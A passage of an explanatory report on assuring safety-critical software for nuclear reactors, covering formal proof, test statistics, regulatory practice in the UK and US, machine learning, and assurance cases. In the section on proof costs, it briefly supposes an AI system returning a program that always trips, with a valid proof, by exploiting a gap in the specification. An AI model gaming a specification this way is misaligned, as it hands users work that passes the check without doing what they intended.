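CompCert still relies on some unverified code, including a routine that copies blocks of memory. Berard and Kreckel replaced most of that routine with a verified one, which made the code that distributes input signals about 1.6 times faster on average. Framatome has not yet added this change to its product. Even after it does, it will have to test the complete protection system, because the proof shows only that the machine code matches the engineer's diagram, not that the diagram is correct.

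### Sandia's controllers

The controllers that Sandia designs for nuclear weapons are good candidates for proof. *Dishwashers of Armageddon* (Armstrong, Evans and colleagues, 2019) compares their complexity to that of a dishwasher, which moves through a short series of states. But each controller has to satisfy many complicated requirements about what it must never do.

Control engineers often draw such a device as a chart of states with arrows between them. *A Domain-Specific Language for High-Consequence Control Software* (Armstrong and Hulette, 2019) presents a version called Q-Charts, in which every chart has an exact mathematical meaning. The engineer begins with a coarse chart and adds detail in stages. Each stage must refine the one before, meaning the detailed controller can do only what the coarser one could. If the coarse controller can't reach the state "armed" without authorisation,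 no refinement of it can. The engineer can prove this property once, on a small chart, instead of on the finished program. A tool then translates the chart into C, circuit descriptions, and the input languages of several proof tools.

Refinement preserves "never" requirements, but a controller that does nothing also satisfies the requirement never to arm without authorisation. The "always" requirement, that the weapon works when the president orders its use, therefore needs its own proof.

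Sandia's engineers use the same mathematics for accidents. Fire or radiation may make a sensor send nonsense, and no one can list every form this might take. So the engineers replace the sensor in the model with one that can send anything at any time. If they can still prove the safety requirement, it holds however the sensor fails. This works very well for a damaged part, but they can't do it for every part at once, because a controller made entirely of parts that can do anything won't satisfy any requirement.

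Armstrong, Evans and colleagues also suspect that some of the benefit of proof comes from keeping a program simple enough to verify, which may make even its unproved parts more robust. As evidence, they cite LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components. Researchers formally analysed parts of it after it was written, and random tests suggest that it is no more robust than other compilers. If they are right, a proof would do less for an existing program that was not designed for verification than CompCert's record suggests.

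### HARDENS, a demonstration for the US regulator

American nuclear operators complain that approval of digital protection systems takes too long and costs too much. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been investigating whether engineers could reach the required assurance faster and more cheaply by producing proofs as they design a system. *Correct-by-Construction Reactor Protection Systems* (Birla, Carte and colleagues, 2024) cites the simple logic of protection systems as one reason for optimism.

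The NRC hired the company Galois to build a demonstration reactor trip system. Galois' *How Do You Modernize Safety Critical Designs in Nuclear Power?* says that the work took nine months and cost a tiny fraction of the usual price, although a demonstrator doesn't have to go through licensing. The project's own description, Galois' *HARDENS*, sets out a chain of models and proofs:

1. The engineers wrote the requirements in a formal language and used solvers to check that they were complete, didn't contradict each other, and that some system could satisfy them all.
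2. They wrote a mathematical model of the whole system, including its sensors, that a computer could run, and checked it against the requirements.
3. For a few critical components, they generated C code from the model and also wrote C code by hand. They then proved that both versions matched the model and each other.
4. They proved that a small processor carried out its instructions as the published definition requires.

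The generated and handwritten versions in step 3 were meant to provide redundancy. The proof is good evidence that neither contains a coding mistake. It also guarantees that any mistake in the model is in both versions, so the second version gives no protection against it.

The chain has some weaker links. Galois relied on tests instead of proof for the complete chip around the processor. Bloomfield (2024), in *Assuring Transformative Technologies*, tried to organise the evidence into an assurance case and found parts of the project incomplete, in places with instructions for generating evidence but no evidence. He also had doubts about the handwritten code for the display and the self-tests. He was not judging whether a plant could use the system. Birla and colleagues at the NRC describe the gaps as mostly in secondary or supporting evidence, and the agency has funded more work to fill them.

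### The falling cost of proof

Until recently, this kind of work was practical for few projects. The National Academies note that the people who verified the best-known systems usually had, or were studying for, a doctorate in the subject. Most of the programs were small, critical and in heavy use. The main exception was iFACTS, a British air traffic control system with 250,000 lines of code. Its programmers used a restricted language and fixed limits on things like the number of aircraft, which let an automatic prover establish more than 150,000 facts in about three hours.

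Proofs also take a lot of work to maintain. When the seL4 developers changed less than 5% of the kernel's code to make one operation more efficient, they needed about a person-year to repair the proof.

Language models suit this work unusually well because the checker rejects a false proof and the model can try again. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, gave off-the-shelf models thousands of formal specifications, mostly for short functions, and asked for a program with a proof for each. The models solved 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language in which an automatic solver does much of the proving. They solved 44% in a verified form of the language Rust and 27% in Lean, where the author usually has to supply more of the proof.

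Models have improved greatly since then, so these rates are probably higher now. But the benchmark supplied the specifications. In a real project engineers have to write their own, and a proof of the wrong one is of little use, however easy it is to produce. If someone asks an AI system for a program that trips whenever two readings are high, it could return one that always trips, with a valid proof, because the specification doesn't say when the program must not trip. A person would notice that omission in a one-line specification, but a missing condition would be much harder to spot in the specification of seL4, which is about a third as long as its C code.

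AI can help to write specifications too, and the National Academies recommend exploring this. But the checker can't compare a formal specification with what an engineer intended. Bloomfield reported in 2024 that a language model translated claims from assurance cases into formal logic with about 96% accuracy. Current models probably do better, but someone still has to read the output to find the remaining mistakes.

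Reducing the work needed for a proof makes it practical to verify a program again after every change. It also lets engineers test a specification by trying to prove properties that should follow from it, such as "no single broken sensor can prevent a trip". If the proof fails, they have found either a fault or a requirement they hadn't thought through.

Simply writing requirements precisely can have a similar effect. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) describes a program that keeps people out of areas with dangerous radiation at GSI, a German accelerator laboratory. The program has too many configurations to test them all. Engineers at GSI wrote the requirements, and two separate teams at the physics laboratory CERN wrote the program and verified it. Putting the requirements into formal terms removed ambiguities, and the developers then corrected the places where the program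 didn't match them.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX to push the aircraft's nose down if the wings met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. Put simply, the requirement was that the software should tilt the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees to lower the nose if the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the chosen sensor showed too steep an angle.

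In October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air flight gave readings about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots pulled it back up more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. A faulty reading led to a similar crash in Ethiopia five months later. The two accidents killed 346 people.

MCAS did what its specification required. Even if engineers had proved the program correct and used a verified compiler and processor, both aircraft would still have crashed.

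Attempting a different proof might have helped. Using Sandia's method, an engineer could have let the sensor send any value and tried to prove that MCAS would never push the nose down repeatedly in level flight. The attempt would have failed almost immediately. After the crashes, Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the angle became too steep. But someone would have had to recognise the hazard before attempting such a proof. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the movement and counteract it, and a proof about the program can't show whether they will.

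Bloomfield and Rushby think this case is typical. They know of no modern aircraft accident caused by software failing to meet its requirements. They attribute all the failures to the requirements and to the failure to check that they dealt with every hazard. The industry has made software meet its requirements this reliably with code reviews, testing and automatic code analysis, and with very little formal proof.

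Their judgment depends partly on how one classifies the causes of an accident. Some software failures have nearly caused one, as on the A330 at Taipei. In other fields, people have died because a program didn't perform the intended calculation, as with the Patriot's clock error at Dhahran, which a proof could have exposed. For airliners, though, Bloomfield and Rushby's account suggests that proof would mainly make verification cheaper, and that reducing accidents would require better hazard analysis.

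### Two kinds of model

Fracture mechanics and formal proof both give exact results about a model. Given values for toughness, stress and shape, the critical crack depth follows from the equation as surely as the result for the trip function follows from the proof. The engineer then has to show that the steel in the vessel has properties close to those assumed in the equation. The steel at Flamanville did not, because the forging contained too much carbon.

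Software has one advantage over physical components. Manufacturers design a processor to follow a logical description and reject chips that don't, so the description usually matches the working hardware exactly, whereas nobody can make steel that matches an equation so closely.

Small errors in the model are much less dangerous for steel than for software. If the toughness is 10% lower than the engineer assumed, the critical crack is 19% shallower, and a margin of 2 easily covers the difference. In a software proof, the effect of a false assumption can be out of proportion to the error. A verified server crashed because of one wrong assumption about how much data a network read returns. Engineers can test the assumptions, as Fonseca and colleagues did, and these tests serve some of the purpose of the steel samples that operators withdraw from a reactor vessel. But the samples show how far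 the steel has changed, whereas a software test usually shows only whether an assumption held on that occasion.

The requirements also differ in how hard they are to specify. A reactor vessel must not burst, which is clear without a hazard analysis. The requirement for a trip function is almost as short, though someone must choose the right limit. For MCAS, the right requirement depended on the aerodynamics, the sensors and the pilots' reactions. Proof therefore comes closest to doing for software what physics does for a vessel when the program is small and has a simple protective function.

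The proof can help assessors estimate the chance that such a guard is imperfect, which Littlewood and Rushby's bound requires. They still have to judge how likely it is that one of the proof's assumptions is false, and they should look hardest at any requirement that the guard shares with the complex program beside it.

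## What evidence do nuclear regulators accept for software?

A proof, a long run of tests without a failure and a separate backup each address some of the ways a protection program can fail. A regulator has to decide whether together they justify starting a particular reactor. British regulators first faced that decision on a large scale at Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk that began supplying electricity in 1995.

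### Sizewell B

The station has two protection systems. The primary one runs on computers and covers every fault the designers considered. The secondary one uses no software, and a minister told Parliament that it would protect only against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989).

According to ONR, the two systems together needed a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁷, typically 10⁻³ from the primary and 10⁻⁴ from the secondary. If an upset happens once a year and both systems cover it, the frequency of unprotected upsets is

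1 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per year

The primary system has to handle alone any upset too rare for the secondary system to cover. If such an upset happens once in 10,000 years, the primary fails to stop it with a frequency of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³, which is again 10⁻⁷ per year. The software therefore had to work 999 times in 1,000, a less demanding target than those in aviation. Multiplying the two systems' pfds also required the systems to fail independently. Nuclear Electric, the company building the station, based its claim of independence on the simplicity of the secondary hardware, which ran no software and so could not repeat the primary's programming errors.

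Hansard (1991) records that the company had already replaced Cegelec's P20 software with a Westinghouse system after a review of the software's difficulties. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), a predecessor of ONR, took the unusual step of publishing its requirements for the protection software. A minister explained in Hansard that the NII wanted excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from prototype to finished product. The NII also consulted regulators in the United States, Canada and France, according to Hansard (1992).

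In January 1993 the British Computer Society, the professional body for computing, sent the NII an open letter. According to Wilkie (1993), in *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell*, the society's main objection was that safety should not depend on every item in a 100,000-line program. The society also saw gaps in the demonstration that the program met its specification, so some errors might remain. It made seven recommendations and suggested upgrading the secondary system. Nuclear Electric's control manager answered that the safety case didn't depend on the software working perfectly.

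Ministers received six letters from MPs and about 300 pre-printed postcards on the subject (Hansard, 1993). In March the NII replied that it was already examining every safety issue in the society's letter, and Nuclear Electric saw no need for changes (Hansard, 1993). The NII still hadn't finished its assessment in October (written answer, Hansard, 1993).

The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. The society was right that nobody could show the program was free of faults, but a pfd of 10⁻³ doesn't require a fault-free program. The society's suggestion about the secondary system was still good, because rare upsets had no backup if the 10⁻³ figure was wrong. If the primary's true pfd had been 0.1, unprotected upsets of both kinds would have been a hundred times as frequent as claimed.

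### The analysis and the tests

Nuclear Electric's case included a mathematical analysis of the program with MALPAS, a set of tools from British military research for static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Ward (1993), in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System*, calls the work retrospective because the analysts started from existing software. MALPAS first checks for structural mistakes, such as code that can never run or a variable that the program reads before giving it a value. It then expresses the outputs of each path through a routine in terms of the inputs, and analysts compare the results with a mathematical specification.

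For example, suppose a routine checks whether a pressure reading is valid and then compares it with the trip limit. The analysis might produce three cases:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading valid and above the limit | Vote to trip |
| Reading valid and not above the limit | Vote not to trip |
| Reading invalid | Vote unchanged from last time |

If the specification requires an invalid reading to count as a vote to trip, the third line is wrong. Tests with working sensors would never reveal this error, but the analysis would, because it covers every possible reading.

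The analysis covered only the source code, so a compiler error could still have made the program running in the plant differ from the one analysed. Ward cites work by two Nuclear Electric engineers, Pavey and Winsborrow, on showing that the source code matches the contents of the memory chips.

The company also planned to test running equipment. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a programme for the second half of 1992 on a representative set of the hardware, using a test rig from Rolls-Royce and Associates. Such a rig imitates the changing sensor signals of a plant upset and records the system's response. It tests parts of the system that static analysis leaves out, such as the processors, wiring and timing, but only for the upsets the testers choose.

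An official study group began work in 1995, the year Sizewell B started up. Its report, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), concluded that only "quite modest" software reliability can be demonstrated and that safety cases shouldn't require more. The group called claims of extremely high reliability from completely independent software systems "not believable". It acknowledged that computers had a good record in safety-critical work, but warned that the record was far too short to show that any of the systems had no dangerous design faults. It also urged the organisations involved at Sizewell B to record what they had learned while people still remembered it.

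### Production excellence and independent confidence building

The NII's demands developed into the procedure British inspectors now use. ONR applies it whenever an operator claims a pfd below about 0.3 for a computer-based system. The safety case must have two legs, one about how the developers made the software and one about what independent examiners found.

The first leg, production excellence, requires the developers to have followed current standards and run a proper quality system. People who didn't specify or design the system must check each stage of the work and then the complete system. For class 1 systems, the highest class, testers should execute every line, branch and path of the code. ONR also says the program should normally run in a fixed sequence without interruptions, and a separate device called a watchdog should force a safe action if the program stops responding.

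Testing continues at the plant. ONR suggests running the hardware through all its inputs and outputs for about 400 hours before commissioning starts. The complete class 1 system should then run on site for an extended period, such as 12 months, before commissioning with nuclear material. A year without a failure is weak statistical evidence for a system that is rarely called on to act, but it gives slow faults time to appear. For example, a counter might overflow after seven weeks, a fault that tests might never reach if each begins from the same state.

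If assessors find weaknesses in how the developers worked, the operator must add compensating activities aimed at those weaknesses. It can't count the same work again in the second leg.

The second leg is independent confidence building. A team independent of the suppliers examines the finished software, preferably with different methods from theirs. It analyses the code with its own tools and reviews the production process and the tests. The team normally waits until the developers have finished all their own checks, so that its results show what those checks missed. For class 1, another group must judge whether the team's combination of checks is rigorous enough. Statistical testing can contribute to either leg.

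A strong second leg may reduce what inspectors expect of the first, but both must be sound. If the independent team finds many faults, the operator has to correct them, re-examine the production process, find out whether similar mistakes exist elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system.

A simple calculation explains the rule. Suppose an independent check finds 80% of the faults in a program. If it finds 4, there were probably about 5, so about 1 remains after those 4 are corrected. If it finds 40 in another program, about 10 remain after correction. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the true detection rate of such a check. But at any given rate below 100%, a higher count means that more faults probably remain.

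ONR grades its expectations by the importance of the system:

| Class | Usual claim for a first safety case | Best claim with stronger evidence | Methods expected from IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | SIL 4 |
| 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
| 3 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² | SIL 1 |

The claims are probabilities of failure on demand, or dangerous failures per year for systems in continuous use, at 95 to 99% confidence. An operator can't avoid the limit by combining several low-integrity control systems that each reduce the risk a little. ONR credits them with a total risk reduction of only about a factor of ten, because their software might share a fault.

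ONR expects a simple hardware-based secondary system, as at Sizewell B, when the required reliability is better than 10⁻⁴ and a failure could release large amounts of radioactive material. It will consider two different computer-based systems as a special case. The operator would need to analyse thoroughly what might make both fail, since ONR regards the independence of two complex programs as an open question despite much research.

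Operators still use much of the Sizewell approach. Engineers tested the protection system for Hinkley Point C, a station under construction in Somerset, at a Framatome facility in Germany. ONR (2024) describes testing as a significant part of the system's safety justification. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* reports plans for the largest formal proof yet with MALPAS. In ONR's *Hinkley Point C inspection ID 54097* (2025), an inspector traced two software modifications through the records and found the arrangements adequate. The inspector kept one action open to make sure engineers properly document how they assess the effects of a change and decide what to retest.

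The procedure can also reveal weaknesses in a new supplier's work. When ONR assessed the UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design, it found shortfalls in the production excellence of a class 1 computer platform. The design also had a hardware-based secondary system.

The latest issue of ONR's guide appears to be from December 2023, and it made no technical changes. The guide is due for review in December 2026, and ONR lists programmable safety systems as one subject of the changes to its broader principles.

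### Why the evidence is mainly deterministic

Most of the evidence behind the limit of 10⁻⁴ is deterministic rather than statistical. ONR tells operators to rely mainly on evidence that the software meets definite requirements. For example, an analyst can show that every loop ends, that no calculation divides by zero, or that the program always finishes its work before the next set of readings arrives. Statistical testing is "highly recommended" as supporting evidence.

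Statistical tests need a realistic operational profile and a reliable oracle, and both can be hard to obtain. Code analysis doesn't require knowing how often each upset occurs. It relies on different assumptions, such as a correct specification, so the two kinds of evidence can partly cover each other's weaknesses.

The other reason is that no accepted method derives a probability of failure from how carefully software was developed. The ATLAS Consortium, which advised ONR on including software in risk models, reviewed 52 documents from nuclear and other high-risk industries. It concluded that no single method can estimate software reliability accurately and that analysts may need to combine two or more. Inferring a pfd of 10⁻⁴ from the use of SIL 4 methods is therefore still a matter of judgement. ONR accepts that better engineering methods could eventually justify a lower figure.

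Risk analysts still need a failure probability for software, because their models of a whole plant multiply and add failure probabilities. They normally use best estimates. ONR notes that about 7,000 failure-free tests support a pfd of 10⁻⁴ at 50% confidence, while 99% confidence requires 46,000. At 99% confidence, the same 7,000 tests support a pfd of only about 7 × 10⁻⁴. If an analyst enters the cautious figure for software and best estimates for pumps and valves, software can look like the plant's main problem only because the confidence levels differ. ATLAS found this in practice, and also found the pessimistic assumption that every software fault disables every redundant channel.

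Other regulators take a similar view. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) sets out the agreed positions of eleven regulators and technical bodies, including those of Canada, China, Germany and the UK. They want evidence about the product, the process the developers actually followed, and the competence of the staff. They also want the regulator and the operator to agree at the start of a project what evidence the operator will produce and when. The task force blames deficiencies in several nuclear software projects for costly delays, and thinks better coordination could have reduced them.

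### The American approach

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) attends the task force's meetings and publishes the task force's document as a technical reference, but doesn't endorse it for regulatory use. Adelard's *Nuclear regulations in transition*, by a consultant who worked on two NRC research projects, contrasts the NRC's deterministic, compliance-based approach with ONR's more probabilistic and goal-based one. An American applicant mostly shows that a design meets specified requirements, while a British operator writes and defends its own argument.

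The NRC's treatment of common cause failure began with hardware. In February 1983 two circuit breakers at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to open when the protection system signalled a shutdown, and the operators had to trip the reactor by hand. The following year the NRC required pressurised water reactors to have separate, diverse equipment that starts emergency feedwater and trips the turbine if the normal reactor trip fails.

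In 1993 the NRC's commissioners adopted a policy for digital protection systems, which works roughly as follows:

1. The applicant assesses where a shared fault could defeat the digital protection.
2. For each accident in the plant's safety analysis, engineers assume that such a fault disables the protection and calculate what happens, using realistic rather than pessimistic assumptions.
3. If the failure would disable a safety function, the applicant provides a diverse means of performing that function or another that gives adequate protection.
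4. The control room has displays and manual controls that don't depend on the protection computers.

Like the European stress tests, the calculation starts by assuming that a layer of protection has failed, so nobody has to estimate how likely the software fault is. The diverse means may be ordinary equipment of good quality, or another digital system if the applicant shows that the same fault is unlikely to affect both systems. NRC guidance also allows operators to act by hand if they have enough time.

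In 2023 the commissioners added a second route, which the NRC put into its guidance for reviewers in 2024. An applicant may now use a risk assessment to show that a common software failure contributes little to the plant's risk, and then justify measures other than a diverse automatic system. Applicants can also propose an alternative to the separate manual controls if the plant would be equally safe. The NRC has been rewriting its regulations under a 2025 executive order, so some of these requirements may change.

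The new route can require an estimate of how often software fails, which the old route avoided. To show that a common-cause software failure contributes little risk, an analyst must either estimate roughly how often it happens or show that the consequences are acceptable even if it is fairly frequent. The second argument is much easier to check because it depends more on the physics of the plant than on the program.

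British and American practice differ most over the backup system. ONR prefers simple hardware, which limits what an operator can gain from using a second program as the backup. It also treats programmable chips, whose circuits engineers configure with a hardware description language, like software, because their design is about as complex. An American applicant has more freedom to use a second program or a programmable chip, provided it can show that the backup differs enough from the main system.

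### 1.6 billion hours

The American industry has argued that common software failures are too rare to deserve so much attention. Its trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, cites research by the Electric Power Research Institute on industrial controllers certified to IEC 61508. Users had run these platforms for more than 1.6 billion hours in total without a reported common cause failure in the platform software. By the zero-failure rule, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

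3 ÷ (1.6 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

About 183,000 years is a lot of experience, and part of the argument holds up. A well-designed platform reads its inputs, runs the user's program and sends the outputs in the same fixed cycle, whether a plant is running normally or in trouble. Experience in a chemical works can therefore be relevant to the same platform in a reactor.

The calculation assumes that users reported every such failure. One missed event would raise the limit only to about 3 × 10⁻⁹. But if users often restart failed controllers without reporting the failure, and manufacturers hear of only one failure in ten, the limit becomes 2 × 10⁻⁸.

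The total also covers several products. If ten unrelated platforms had contributed equally, each would have 160 million hours and a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The pooled hours support a statement about the average certified platform, but a reactor will use a specific version of one platform.

A bigger difficulty is that a protection system may fail only when something calls on it. Suppose each installation faced a real demand once in ten years. The 1.6 billion hours would then contain about 18,000 demands, and even if every one succeeded, the limit on the pfd would be

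3 ÷ 18,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁴

That is slightly worse than the best figure ONR allows. With one demand a year, it would be about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. Which calculation applies depends on whether the platform behaves differently during a demand, which an engineer can investigate from its design. If it runs the same cycle during a demand as at other times, the hours are good evidence.

They are still evidence only about the platform. The user's own program decides when to trip the reactor, and both the program and its requirements differ from plant to plant. A wrong trip limit in that program could make four channels fail together even while the platform works perfectly. The industry's record supports using a certified platform instead of a new one, and it could reasonably reduce the testing the platform needs. It is weak evidence on whether the whole protection system needs a diverse backup. The task force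 similarly treats operating experience as support for the safety case of existing software.

### Machine learning

Regulators have so far tried to fit machine learning into this framework rather than replace the framework. In September 2024 ONR, the NRC and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. They proposed matching the rigour of the evidence to the consequences of a failure and to how much the system can do without a person's approval. They also wanted developers to apply existing safety and security engineering, assess the whole system with its human users, and manage it throughout its life.

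The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software stated in its 2026 revision that its common positions "remain applicable" to AI, including machine learning. This standard is demanding for the highest class of system because the positions assume that engineers can state requirements and trace them into the design.

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British safety consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR, examines why that is difficult. AI systems would be assessed on the same two legs as other software. For production excellence, there is little settled good practice for AI, and what exists may soon be out of date. Even perfect compliance might achieve less than it does for other software. At each stage of ordinary development, engineers can find and remove mistakes from the stage before, because they can trace a requirement to the code that implements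 it. A trained model's behaviour depends largely on its training data, and nobody can point to the part of the model that implements a given requirement. Retraining the model to correct one mistake can change its response to every other input.

Independent checking has problems too. Static analysis can show that the code running the model won't crash, but it usually can't show that the model will recognise a person in a picture. That leaves testing, and Adelard doubts that any amount of it could give confidence comparable to what we have in conventional software, because a model's response to one input is a poor guide to its response to the next.

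This is somewhat too pessimistic about statistical testing, which doesn't need neighbouring inputs to behave alike. If a model stays fixed, failure-free tests drawn from the right operational profile count as much as they would for a hand-written program. But the right profile is hard to define for something like camera images, and people may have to judge every answer. The tests would also be only part of one leg. For models that continue to learn in service, Adelard thinks assurance is probably infeasible in most cases, because someone would have to show that every possible change is safe.

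Adelard therefore recommends concentrating on the system around the AI. A monitor can restrict what the model does, just as guards do for complex programs. Human supervisors are harder to rely on, because they must notice that something is wrong in time to put the plant in a safe state, and an AI system may reach a good result by steps that look like a failure. Many proposed uses avoid the problem by keeping the AI out of live operation. If a model suggests a design or a maintenance schedule, engineers can often check it before using it.

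AI may also enter safety systems through bought-in products, which Adelard expects to contain more and more code written by language models. An assessor could check such code with the usual tools, but the first leg would require evidence about how the supplier produced and reviewed it.

Operators can also use AI to write the safety case. The consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) would require a safety case's owner to check that any AI-generated material is fit for purpose, and to tell readers where AI has substantially influenced the content or analysis. ONR planned to use AI in preparing the new principles too, listing "artificial intelligence (AI)-enhanced drafting" as one of the review's three phases (ONR, 2025). None of these documents approves a machine-learning system for tripping a reactor.

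## Does an assurance case make the evidence more trustworthy?

The evidence for a protection system may include a test log, a proof and an audit of the supplier. None of these alone is enough reason to believe that the reactor will trip, so someone has to explain how they together support that conclusion. In an assurance case, the operator writes that explanation as a structured argument that others can check.

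A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system or its surroundings, such as "the oracle recognises every missed trip". Evidence is a record of something people observed or did, such as a test log. An argument explains why evidence or smaller claims justify a larger claim. Together they usually form a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

Engineers began drawing these trees in the 1990s, and two notations became common. Adelard developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), and researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). They differ mostly in vocabulary:

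| Part of the tree | CAE | GSN |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that needs support | Claim | Goal |
| The reason why the parts below justify it | Argument | Strategy |
| A supporting record | Evidence | Solution |

GSN also has a symbol for context, such as "plant demands as listed in the fault schedule". This phrase is a reference rather than a claim, so a reviewer can't judge whether it is true. If safety depends on the fault schedule being complete, the author should add a separate goal for its completeness.

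### A case for a trip function

Suppose the top claim is that a trip function fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The simplest assurance case has a single step. The evidence is a report that the program passed 46,000 random tests, and by the zero-failure rule that result gives 99% confidence in the claim.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) works through a case of this kind and finds a problem with how the evidence is worded. Almost any program will eventually pass 46,000 tests. One that fails once in a hundred demands would need only about 46,500 attempts. The claim should be that the program handled 46,000 demands in a row without failing, and that it did not fail in any other tests. The last condition matters because a program with a pfd of exactly 10⁻⁴ would produce a clean run of that length after about a million tests on average, and a careless tester might report only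 that run.

A better case separates what happened in the tests from the reasons for relying on them:

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The program handled 46,000 demands in succession without failure, and no other failures occurred | The complete test log |
| The oracle would have recognised a wrong response | Trials in which the oracle had to detect faults in deliberately broken programs |
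| The tests were independent and had the same probabilities as demands in the plant | Plant records, the fault schedule and the design of the test generator |
| The plant will run the program that the testers examined | A bit-by-bit comparison of the two copies |

There is still a hidden assumption that nothing else could make the tests misleading. If the laboratory used a faster processor than the plant's, all four smaller claims could be true and the trip could still come too late. The author can add a claim about the processor, but the case also needs a claim that the list is complete, with evidence that someone has searched systematically for other problems.

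Real cases contain assumptions like this too. *Safety Argumentation for a Nuclear Reactor Protection System* (Gao, Karpati and colleagues, 2023) presents part of a case for the trip function of the APR1400, a Korean reactor design. It takes the viewpoint of an assessor who writes their own case to help judge the applicant's. The paper divides possible failures into single random failures, systematic failures that affect several items at once, and everything else. The last category makes it clear that the first two may be incomplete.

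Gao and colleagues require engineers to identify each random failure, work out its characteristics and address it. They point out that this approach assumes the industry's usual methods are good enough, and cite the underestimated tsunami at Fukushima as a case where those methods weren't.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby think that many assurance cases leave their authors too much freedom. Their stricter method, Assurance 2.0, originally allowed five kinds of step:

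| Step | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Make a vague claim precise | "Reliable enough" becomes "pfd below 10⁻⁴" |
| Substitution | Replace a claim about one thing with a claim about another | The machine code meets the specification because the C code does and the compiler is correct |
| Decomposition | Divide a claim into parts | The plant is protected against each hazard on a list |
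| Calculation | Work out one value from others | The pfd of two systems follows from their separate pfds and their dependence |
| Evidence incorporation | Connect a claim to a record | The log contains 46,000 successive successes |

Each step can have a side-claim, which gives the conditions under which the reasoning works. For the decomposition in the table, the side-claim is that the list includes every hazard and that the engineers have considered hazards both separately and in combination.

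*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) also separates what engineers measure from what they conclude from it. For example, engineers might find that their tests executed every part of a program and conclude that it contains no unreachable code. The conclusion needs a side-claim that they measured coverage of the machine code rather than the source code, since a compiler can add or rearrange instructions.

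The method requires deductive steps, in which the larger claim must be true if the smaller claims and the side-claim are all true. Many existing assurance cases use inductive steps, in which the smaller claims make the larger one likely but don't guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby object that this gap could conceal a safety flaw. During early development, they let engineers fill a gap with the placeholder claim "something missing here", which has no evidence and so reminds everyone that the work is unfinished.

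Writing an assumption into an assurance case lets a reviewer ask for evidence of it, but doesn't remove the uncertainty. The assumption "we have found every way the tests could mislead us" is as hard to establish as the original conclusion, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such premises are only plausible.

### Weighing evidence

Evidence for a claim is useful only if it would be less likely to appear if the claim were false. Suppose testers argue that their oracle is sound because it worked well with the previous version of the program, but the requirements have changed since then. A sound oracle might have a 95% chance of passing that check, while one that mishandles only the new requirements might have a 90% chance.

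One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, due to the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares these two chances:

weight = [P(evidence if claim true) − P(evidence if claim false)] ÷ [P(evidence if claim true) + P(evidence if claim false)]

The old check has a weight of only 0.05 ÷ 1.85 ≈ 0.03. If the testers instead try the oracle on deliberately broken versions of the new program, and an unsound oracle has only a 10% chance of passing, the weight is 0.85 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 0.81.

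An assessor who was already 90% confident in the oracle would be 90.5% confident after the old check and 98.8% confident after the new one. Almost all of the 90.5% comes from what the assessor believed beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements such as "high" and "low" to numbers like these.

### Theories and defeaters

Many safety cases need the same subarguments. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that specialists write these once, as "theories", and that other people examine them before anyone uses them in a case. A theory of statistical testing, for example, would list the conditions for valid tests and explain why they are sufficient. Whoever writes the trip function case would then only have to show that its tests met those conditions. In a 2024 summary of the method, Bloomfield and Rushby propose that standards bodies publish theories instead of guidelines.

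A mistake in a theory could affect every assurance case that uses it, like the error in the 1994 analysis of message delays in cars. But a widely used theory is likely to receive more scrutiny than an argument one team writes for one product, and if someone finds a mistake, the other cases that need attention are easier to identify.

The people writing the case also have to record defeaters, which are specific doubts about it. Some defeaters undercut the evidence, such as the objection that testers checked the oracle only against old requirements. Others rebut a claim directly, such as a missed trip found in the log. For each defeater, the writers must show that the doubt is mistaken, change the system or the case to deal with it, or accept it as a residual doubt because the risk is negligible. They can stop when they are confident that no credible new information would change the decision.

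Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains in applying the method to AI. If nobody can show that the oracle recognises missed trips, the 46,000 successes provide no support for the top claim, however impressive the rest of the evidence is.

### Two legs and a shared mistake

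An operator who doubts one line of argument can add another. British assessors did this for Sizewell B's software, and TAGSI for reactor vessels. The benefit depends on whether the assumptions behind the two arguments could both be wrong at once.

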